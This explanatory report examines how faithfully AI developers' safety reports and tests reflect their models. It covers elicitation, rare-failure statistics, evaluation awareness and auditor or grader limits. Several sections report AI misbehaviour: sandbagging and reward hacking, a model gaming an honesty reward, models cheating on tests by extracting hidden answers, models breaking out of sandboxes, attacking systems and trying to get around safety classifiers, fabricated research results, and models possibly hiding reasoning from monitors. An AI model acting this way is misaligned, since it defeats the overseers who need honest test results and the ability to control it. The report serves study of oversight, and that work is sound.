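# How well AI developers' safety reports match the real state of their systems

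## What developers report, and what an accurate report would be

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also test those systems for danger and publish the findings. The tests look for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for bad conduct by the system itself, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. A self-report here means a developer's statement about its own system or conduct, not what a chatbot writes about itself. Outsiders rely on self-reports because they rarely see the raw test results and usually cannot test unreleased systems themselves.

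### The documents

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal results and memos | Testers and researchers | Colleagues, a safety committee, executives | Throughout training and testing; most stay inside the company |
| Safety framework | Company leadership | Staff, regulators, the public | Ahead of the models it governs, with frequent revisions |
| System card | Staff who built and tested the model | Users, researchers, journalists | With a model's release |
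| Risk report | In-house experts, with approval from the top | Directors, staff, outside reviewers; the public gets a redacted version | Every few months |
| Incident report | The developer | Regulators, sometimes the public | Days or weeks after the event |

A safety framework is a written policy in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it watches for and says what it will do if they appear. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments. Frameworks rely on thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which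 OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at "Critical" introduces a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards must be in place during development.

Developers use judgment to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance, but its framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. By September 1, OpenAI's position in *Path to Astra* was that Astra did meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent,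 but the September one needs evidence of the ability, whereas the August one needs only a lack of evidence for safety. Anthropic (2026) also relied on judgment when it determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It conceded in the same announcement that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

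Vague wording makes such verdicts hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the policies of twelve developers, found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Newer versions are more complete but still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies. The frameworks also change, and in August Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting the one it was using to judge Astra.

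A system card, which some companies call a "model card" or "model report", accompanies a new model and describes its tests, abilities, risks and safeguards. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* traces the form to model cards, which researchers proposed in 2019 as short documents. But Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models ran to 122 pages, two of them on evaluations by outsiders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

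A risk report is a developer's argument about how large the risks from its systems are, including systems that only its own staff use. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires one every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out. An incident report covers an event in which a system did something unauthorized or harmful that its developer did not intend. California's law SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

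### From the system to the reader

Information about a system's real abilities and tendencies goes through several steps before it reaches an outside reader, and things can go wrong at each one. Testers run trials and write up what they saw, someone condenses the write-up for management, and the company publishes a text. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, follows a similar route through thresholds, evaluations, internal review and selective disclosure.

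A safety report can show good results on every test and still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. Testing can also come too late. METR has argued that a check just before public release does nothing about harms that begin during training or internal use, such as theft of the model or sabotage of research by an AI agent.

A test can also give a wrong picture of a model. OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 included a virology exam on which o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which wrote the exam, ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Scores on the easier version had probably hit a ceiling. Results also depend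 on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Sound test results must then reach the people who make decisions. At OpenAI, staff compile the scores and "any noteworthy observations" into an internal Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders who recommend safeguards. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The staff who compile the report decide what is noteworthy, and if they leave out a tester's odd finding, everyone who relies on the report can be honest and still be wrong.

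The wording of a report can also soften as it passes up through management, so that "failed" becomes "showed room for improvement". Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by sending colleagues' criticisms of a draft risk report to the chief executive along with the draft, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. An objection can therefore reach the directors even if the drafters ignored it.

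The company then decides what to publish. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize results, for example to protect trade secrets or safety. Anthropic gives similar grounds for redaction but promises to disclose that each redaction exists. This lets readers ask about the missing material, which they couldn't do if a summary left it out without notice.

Even a complete and correct report goes out of date. An Anthropic risk report describes the company's systems on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the information in the latest available report can be about seven months old by then. The policy provides for separate analyses between reports when there is a significantly more capable or riskier model, so the longest delays should affect less worrying models, provided the company recognizes which ones are worrying.

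### Five true sentences about one test

Suppose that a company tests a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, to see whether it will take a password that it has orders to leave alone. (The company and the numbers are invented.) The agent takes the password in 3 of 200 trials. In 12 of the 200 the password lay in the folder where the agent was working, and all 3 thefts happened in those 12. The previous model had taken the password in 6 of 200 trials. Customers will run the new agent 10,000 times a day. The company could publish any of these sentences:

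- The agent respected the restriction in 98.5% of trials.
- The agent stole a password during safety testing.
- Thefts fell by half compared with the previous model.
- With the password in plain view, the agent took it one time in four.
- At the measured rate, 10,000 runs a day would mean 150 thefts a day.

All of these statements are accurate, but a company could use them to make the agent seem either safer or more dangerous than the evidence shows. The 98.5% figure makes the agent sound nearly safe, while saying only that it stole a password makes it sound alarming. "Fell by half" suggests progress, but if both models were equally prone to theft, a gap of 3 against 6 or wider would appear in about half of such comparisons. "One time in four" suggests that the agent steals whatever it finds, but the figure rests on only 12 trials. The estimate of 150 thefts a day holds only if customers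 leave passwords exposed as often as the testers did, which they probably don't.

A report is accurate if it leaves a competent reader with about the same expectations as someone who has seen the raw results. For the password test, this takes a few lines. There were 3 thefts in 200 trials, all among the 12 trials with the password in view. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate under these test conditions is roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. The reader also needs the older model's result of 6 thefts in 200 trials, the version and date of the test, how hard the testers tried to tempt the agent, and which kinds of theft they did not test.

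Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed, but gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, though one comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the exam. Without changing any of Google's scores, the added comparison makes the model look near or above expert level, whereas the original report made it look like a modest upgrade.

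### Four faults

A report can mislead people through lying, selective disclosure, honest error or overconfidence. Lying means stating what one believes to be false. If the password company knew of the 3 thefts and wrote that there were none, it lied. If it printed only the 98.5%, that is selective disclosure, in which every statement is true but the reader lacks something needed to understand it. If the logging software missed two further thefts and the company reported 3 in good faith, it made an honest error. If the company concluded from its 200 trials that the agent is safe with passwords, it was overconfident, even if the conclusion turns out to be true, because it was more certain than the evidence justified.

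The faults need different remedies. Lies require penalties, protection for employees who speak up, and someone with the power to compare public statements with internal records. These measures do little about honest errors, because the internal records contain the same mistake. A second team with a better test can find it, as SecureBio did with o3. A fixed list of required contents helps against selective disclosure. Reed and colleagues checked three system cards against one such list, the STREAM reporting standard, whose items include the exact model version, the number of questions and the elicitation methods. Another item, meant to counter overconfidence, is that developers should state which results would prove their conclusion wrong. None of the three cards included a concrete statement of this kind.

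Confusing these faults does harm. If critics treat every corrected figure as a lie, employees have good reason to test less and write less down. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, for fear of having to disclose what they find.

The faults can look identical from outside. The Gemini report alone is not enough to tell whether Google dropped the human scores to make the model look less dangerous or never thought to include them. To tell the difference, one needs to know who knew what, and when. Companies occasionally disclose some of this. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The company already knew about this testing error, which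 it had recorded in an internal Capability Report. Anthropic added that it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. That may well be right, but the announcement does not give readers enough information to check it.

### Systems in use before the public hears of them

There has long been a delay between building an AI system and describing it publicly. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Companies now give their models more work during this delay. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count only systems available exclusively within the company. Charnock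 and colleagues also count models already on sale if the developer uses them for sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data. The wider definition seems more useful for judging reports, because a released model that helps build its successor can do damage in that work that no customer would notice.

Anthropic says its Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". This use followed a 24-hour period of alignment testing, which checks whether a model's conduct matches its developer's intentions. OpenAI staff can give a model in internal use access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of a policy statement that OpenAI published in November 2026. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use versions without the usual refusals for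 their own research. A system card for the public product may therefore describe a more restricted system than the one the company uses internally.

Once a model is on sale, users complain, researchers probe it and competitors look for weaknesses, so a false statement about it has some chance of coming to light. A model used only internally produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, and outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. The delay before public release could grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, but companies would have an obvious commercial reason to keep such models from rivals.

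Companies can report sooner when they want to. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. But the 30 days start only when the company itself determines that the model meets that threshold. Under such a rule, a developer that is slow to test a model or decide how risky it is can use the model for months before publishing and still comply.

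Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check. But they think the incentives to mislead are weak, because published frameworks and reports leave a written record that regulators can later hold against a company. This is a fair argument about lying, but it is much weaker for the other faults. People who believe their own mistaken or overconfident report have no reason to fear the record, and an omission is discovered only if someone eventually sees what the company left out.

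## How tests can misjudge a system

A developer can publish every result it has and still mislead readers if its measurements are wrong. A poor test can miss a dangerous ability or indicate a skill that the model doesn't have outside the test.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation depends partly on the tools that testers give a model. Coding agents, for example, work inside a harness, software that lets a model run commands, read the output and try again. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from better harnesses, namely Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If so, a developer that tested a model in a plain harness would have reported its results honestly but still badly underestimated what customers could soon do with the same model. The post also complains that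 METR does not test with these two products, but METR's *Notes* include time measurements with both from February 2026.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that a model breaks into a practice server in 10% of attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will report a 10% success rate. An attacker who can try 20 times without penalty will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. (This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model fails for the same reason every time, more attempts help much less.)

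A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident in the scores, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). This evidence is useful, but it depends on OpenAI answering accurately and on GPT-5 writing down what drove its behavior.

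### Tests that are too easy

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly all of the tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, METR needs enough long tasks that the model fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported in an article on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its time horizon. One more success or failure on a long task can change such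 an estimate substantially.

The human times are also uncertain. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This stability helps forecasters, but a company deciding whether a model has reached a safety threshold needs to know how capable that model is now.

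In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

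Such tasks are hard enough that strong models can still fail, but experts must judge the answers because a computer cannot simply check them. This is slow and allows more disagreement. Trials that compare people's speed with and without AI have other problems. For example, METR noted in February 2026 that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a clean measure.

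### Rare failures

Capability tests are meant to measure the most a model can do, while behavior tests usually measure how often it does something bad. The worst behavior may be too rare to appear during testing.

If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million actions.

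If the company with the password-stealing agent retrained it and then saw no thefts in 1,000 trials, that result would still be compatible with 30 thefts a day among customers who run it 10,000 times daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials can't establish that. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a theft.

Those trials must also be independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and run each one many times. If a model's behavior depends mostly on the scenario, 20 scenarios run 50 times each are closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, so the bound is about 14%.

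Anthropic's search for cases of unauthorized access to outside systems shows how rare serious failures can be. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, largely from testing and training, and identified four incidents, or about one for every 120 million transcripts. A random sample of several thousand would almost certainly have contained none. In many of the transcripts, the model probably had no route to the internet, so the ratio is not a failure rate for ordinary use. An earlier, narrower search by Anthropic had missed one of the four incidents.

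The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR stressed the need to define which distribution of tasks a score should represent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real work. In METR's tasks, a computer can score every result, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes are seldom penalized. Witkin also notes that no model at that time had a success rate above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. An average score will overstate ability if real work contains a larger share of messy tasks than the test does. A measured failure rate can be too high or too low, because customers may give an agent fewer or more chances to do harm than the testers did.

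### Evaluation awareness

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its test results can fail to predict its behavior in real use at all. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

Suppose a model recognizes a share a of n trials as tests and always behaves well in them. Testers can learn how it behaves elsewhere only from the other (1 − a)n trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate there becomes 3/((1 − a)n). If the model recognizes 20% of 1,000 clean trials, the bound rises only from 0.3% to about 0.38%. If it recognizes 99%, only 10 trials count and the exact bound is about 26%. If it recognizes them all, the results are compatible with any failure rate, and running another million trials would not help.

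In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The paper measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Training against these actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them. They could not rule out that some of the drop in covert actions came from the model noticing the tests.

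Later models seem better at noticing when they are being tested. In a November 2026 study among METR's notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. The study compared only kinds of test, so it doesn't measure how well models distinguish tests from real work. Still, it casts doubt on the calculation above, which treats the unrecognized trials as typical. If models recognize tests by the temptation in them, the trials they fail to recognize will tend to contain little temptation.

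Models can also mistake reality for a test. Before some of the 2026 break-ins, testers had wrongly told Claude models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have interpreted evidence of real systems in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. A model that treats a situation as fictional may do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real, so an unrealistic test can also overstate danger.

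Researchers look for evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. But a model may conceal its reasoning, so it may have noticed a test even if the transcript never mentions one. METR has studied how well models follow instructions about what to write in their chains of thought. On unfamiliar tasks, four models followed these instructions an average of 2.9% of the time before extra training and 8.8% after it. Both rates are low, which suggests that these models had little control over their written reasoning, but a small amount of training was enough to triple the rate.

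### Training that rewards the wrong thing

Developers train models on many practice tasks, called environments, in which a program or another model awards points for success. If an environment has a flaw, a model can collect the points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The model may then do the same in safety tests.

Anthropic described several such problems on August 31, 2026. In February it had undone three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. A safety test that counted caveats as a sign of honesty would have given it a high score.

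By spring, Anthropic was making environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty configuration, and returned them to use only after repairing them. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

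To test how hackable training environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted computing environment, attacked other systems, interfered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is good evidence that faulty training can produce dangerous behavior. But the public models might have recognized the simulations, so it is weaker evidence that they are safe.

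Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack rewards, and it has been building tools to spot such behavior since then. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family the company assessed for alignment during training.

Training can also inflate scores without any cheating. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl warn in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes optimize for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real applications. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the automated checks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. If a developer reported only the pass rate, the score would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone who took it as a measure of useful work.

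### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

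| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | No reliable estimate |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate Sol, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits Sol with solutions it never produced. Discarding them leaves no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

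METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgment may well be correct, but METR's own test did little to support it. If a system card quoted only the 11.3 hours, readers would not know how much that figure depended on the treatment of cheating.

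### Testing one version and using another

Developers change models until shortly before release, and afterwards they add tools, alter instructions and adjust safeguards, so the version tested may differ from the one in use. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one. Anthropic similarly weakens the safeguards against hacking for some outside testers so they can measure the underlying ability. That is the right choice for a capability test, but the score is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can get the protected product to do. A test of the protected product may not show what the developer's own staff can do, because they may be using a less restricted version.

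A system card can also leave out the newest models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, while METR got 1.9 after including unreleased models.

In its June 2026 progress report, METR argued that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release for addressing risks from misalignment. Company-wide assessments can cover whatever models staff are using at the time, but the company still has to tell the assessors which versions exist and what access each one has.

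### When models test other models

Developers increasingly use AI to run and grade safety tests. Anthropic's Petri uses AI agents to build test environments for other models. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the company has also built three agents that look for hidden goals and other alarming behavior, and it used them to help audit Claude 4. In the search for break-ins, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work.

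A grader's mistakes affect the test result. If a grader catches a random share s of failures and passes all n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(sn). With a grader that catches 80% of failures, the bound after 1,000 trials is 0.375%, compared with 0.3% for a perfect grader, which is a tolerable difference. But mistakes are rarely random. If the grader always misses one kind of misconduct, no number of trials gives a bound for that kind. A second grader built from the same model may well miss it too, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

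A grader can also raise too many false alarms. If one transcript in 100,000 contains a real failure and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers will have to read about 1,000 harmless transcripts for each real failure. They could easily start dismissing flags without much thought. Developers can estimate how often the grader misses failures and how often it raises false alarms by planting known failures among the transcripts and having people read a random sample, including transcripts that the grader passed.

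Using the grader's verdicts in training is riskier still, because a model can learn to get high grades without doing the task well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi says he thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits what Anthropic observed when its model exploited the honesty reward.

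A model that summarizes test results influences a safety report by choosing which observations reach the staff who write it. According to R&D World, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model had fabricated research results in some cases. A company that let such a model summarize its safety tests would need to check the summary against the original transcripts. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason for caution, since deciding what matters in a strange transcript also takes judgment.

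### Attempts to improve the measurements

Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity to try to work out what the model is representing or computing. In principle, this could reveal that a model recognized a test even if the model never wrote that it had. Anthropic said in August that it was using such methods to find out whether Claude had realized that the internet access in the break-ins was real, but had no results to report at that point. These methods also need checking, because a failure to find a sign of evaluation awareness could mean that the model was unaware or that the researchers were looking for the wrong sign.

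Another approach is to measure models on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

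In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A gap this large is a reason to be wary of treating a benchmark score as a forecast of real performance. But companies choose which internal data to release, and staff choose which tasks to give to agents, so these figures have selection problems too. Real work is also a poor place to look for catastrophic conduct, because a developer can't give a model a real chance to cause a disaster to see whether it will, and has to use simulations instead.

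Developers can also disclose the faults in their own tests, as Anthropic did with its training environments and OpenAI did with cheating by GPT-5.6. Readers can then discount the affected results. The visible misconduct in Sol somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had detected it and shared information about internal incidents. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low number of reported faults could therefore mean better training or better concealment, and METR does not think outside testers can distinguish between the two before release without deep access to the company's internal systems.

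## Whether published safety claims follow from the published evidence

A developer with sound test results still has to decide what they mean for safety. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to explain this step. All three published test results that often looked strong, then concluded that their models were not too dangerous.

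### OpenAI's o3 and the missing step

OpenAI's card for o3 gave results for four sets of questions on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was "reaching saturation", or becoming too easy. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that could give that help would meet OpenAI's High threshold, so OpenAI was placing o3 just below that threshold.

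OpenAI may have been right to rate o3 below High. Answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one, and a novice with an excellent adviser may still lack the manual skill, equipment or materials. If this was OpenAI's reasoning, it could have said that a model below High can still get expert-level scores on written tests, and named the evidence that would put a model at High, such as a trial in which novices did better laboratory work with o3's help. But OpenAI gave no rule for turning scores into a risk level, so readers could not tell what results would have changed its rating.

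Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. OpenAI's card stated its claims about o3 and described the tests, but did not give evidence that the tests supported the claims.

Stein-Perlman had similar complaints about Google and Anthropic. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. He couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a weaker model could still be dangerous. Anthropic had also written of an earlier model that one biology benchmark was saturated and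 could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported scores below the threshold on that benchmark without mentioning its earlier view.

OpenAI's hacking tests had the same problem. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises, but its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say how many would be sufficient. Google also gave no cutoff, but Stein-Perlman accepted that its models' scores were low enough to suggest safety.

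Stein-Perlman also thought that weak elicitation made many of the reported scores too low. When Google DeepMind recalculated the score on its only test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's performance rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta's model still had no dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was true even though its argument was bad. He described these examples as cherry-picked, so they show how large such errors can be but not how common they are.

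### What later system cards changed

A year later, Anthropic explained much more of its reasoning. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked risky requests in biology and hacking. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went to a few trusted partners.

Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it assumed the model would and applied the matching protections. OpenAI had also been uncertain about o3 but left it below the threshold. Anthropic's approach seems better when the possible harm is this large, because wrongly assuming a model is dangerous leads only to some unnecessary safeguards.

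A separate threshold for novel weapons was whether the model could replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could not, because it was weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors. But the company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and might already match top specialists in a few areas. Anthropic named the weaknesses it relied on, so a biologist can dispute how much they matter, whereas the o3 card gave no argument to assess.

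Anthropic gave two reasons for ruling out the threshold for automated AI research: AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress, and Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The first reason is numerical, so readers know what finding would overturn it, although they depend on Anthropic to measure it.

The words for overall risk are still vague. In the summary of the June card, Anthropic called the risk from models acting against their developer's intentions "low". Later in the card, it called the risk of significant harm from such actions "very low". In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.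 Because the June summary had already said "low", anyone who had read only that part of the June card would have thought the rating was unchanged.

Some cards now include evidence from real use. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had found the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 per million. Such figures avoid the problem of unrealistic tests, but they cover only what the monitoring caught.

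Anthropic also publishes corrections. The day after the card for Claude Mythos Preview came out in April, Anthropic (2026) removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had wrongly attributed to the new model. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. All these improvements come from one company, so they don't show that the rest of the industry has changed in the same way.

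### Counting the claims that outsiders can check

Other researchers have tried to measure how common unsupported claims are. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared three system cards with the STREAM reporting standard. Mahule (*From Claims to Compliance*) and Chaudhury (*From Claim to Check*) later presented audits at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

| Audit | Sample | Scoring | Result |
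|---|---|---|---|
| Mahule | 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, from 68 model cards and 24 benchmark reports | Three-point, OECD-aligned scale | 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated; for safety claims alone, 26.3% and 28.1% |
| Chaudhury | 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers | Six-field rubric for reproducibility | 21% directly verifiable |
| Reed and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks in the cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | STREAM criteria that applied to each benchmark | At least partly met for the best-reported benchmark: 11 of 20 (o3), 11 of 23 (Claude 4), 5 of 19 (Gemini) |

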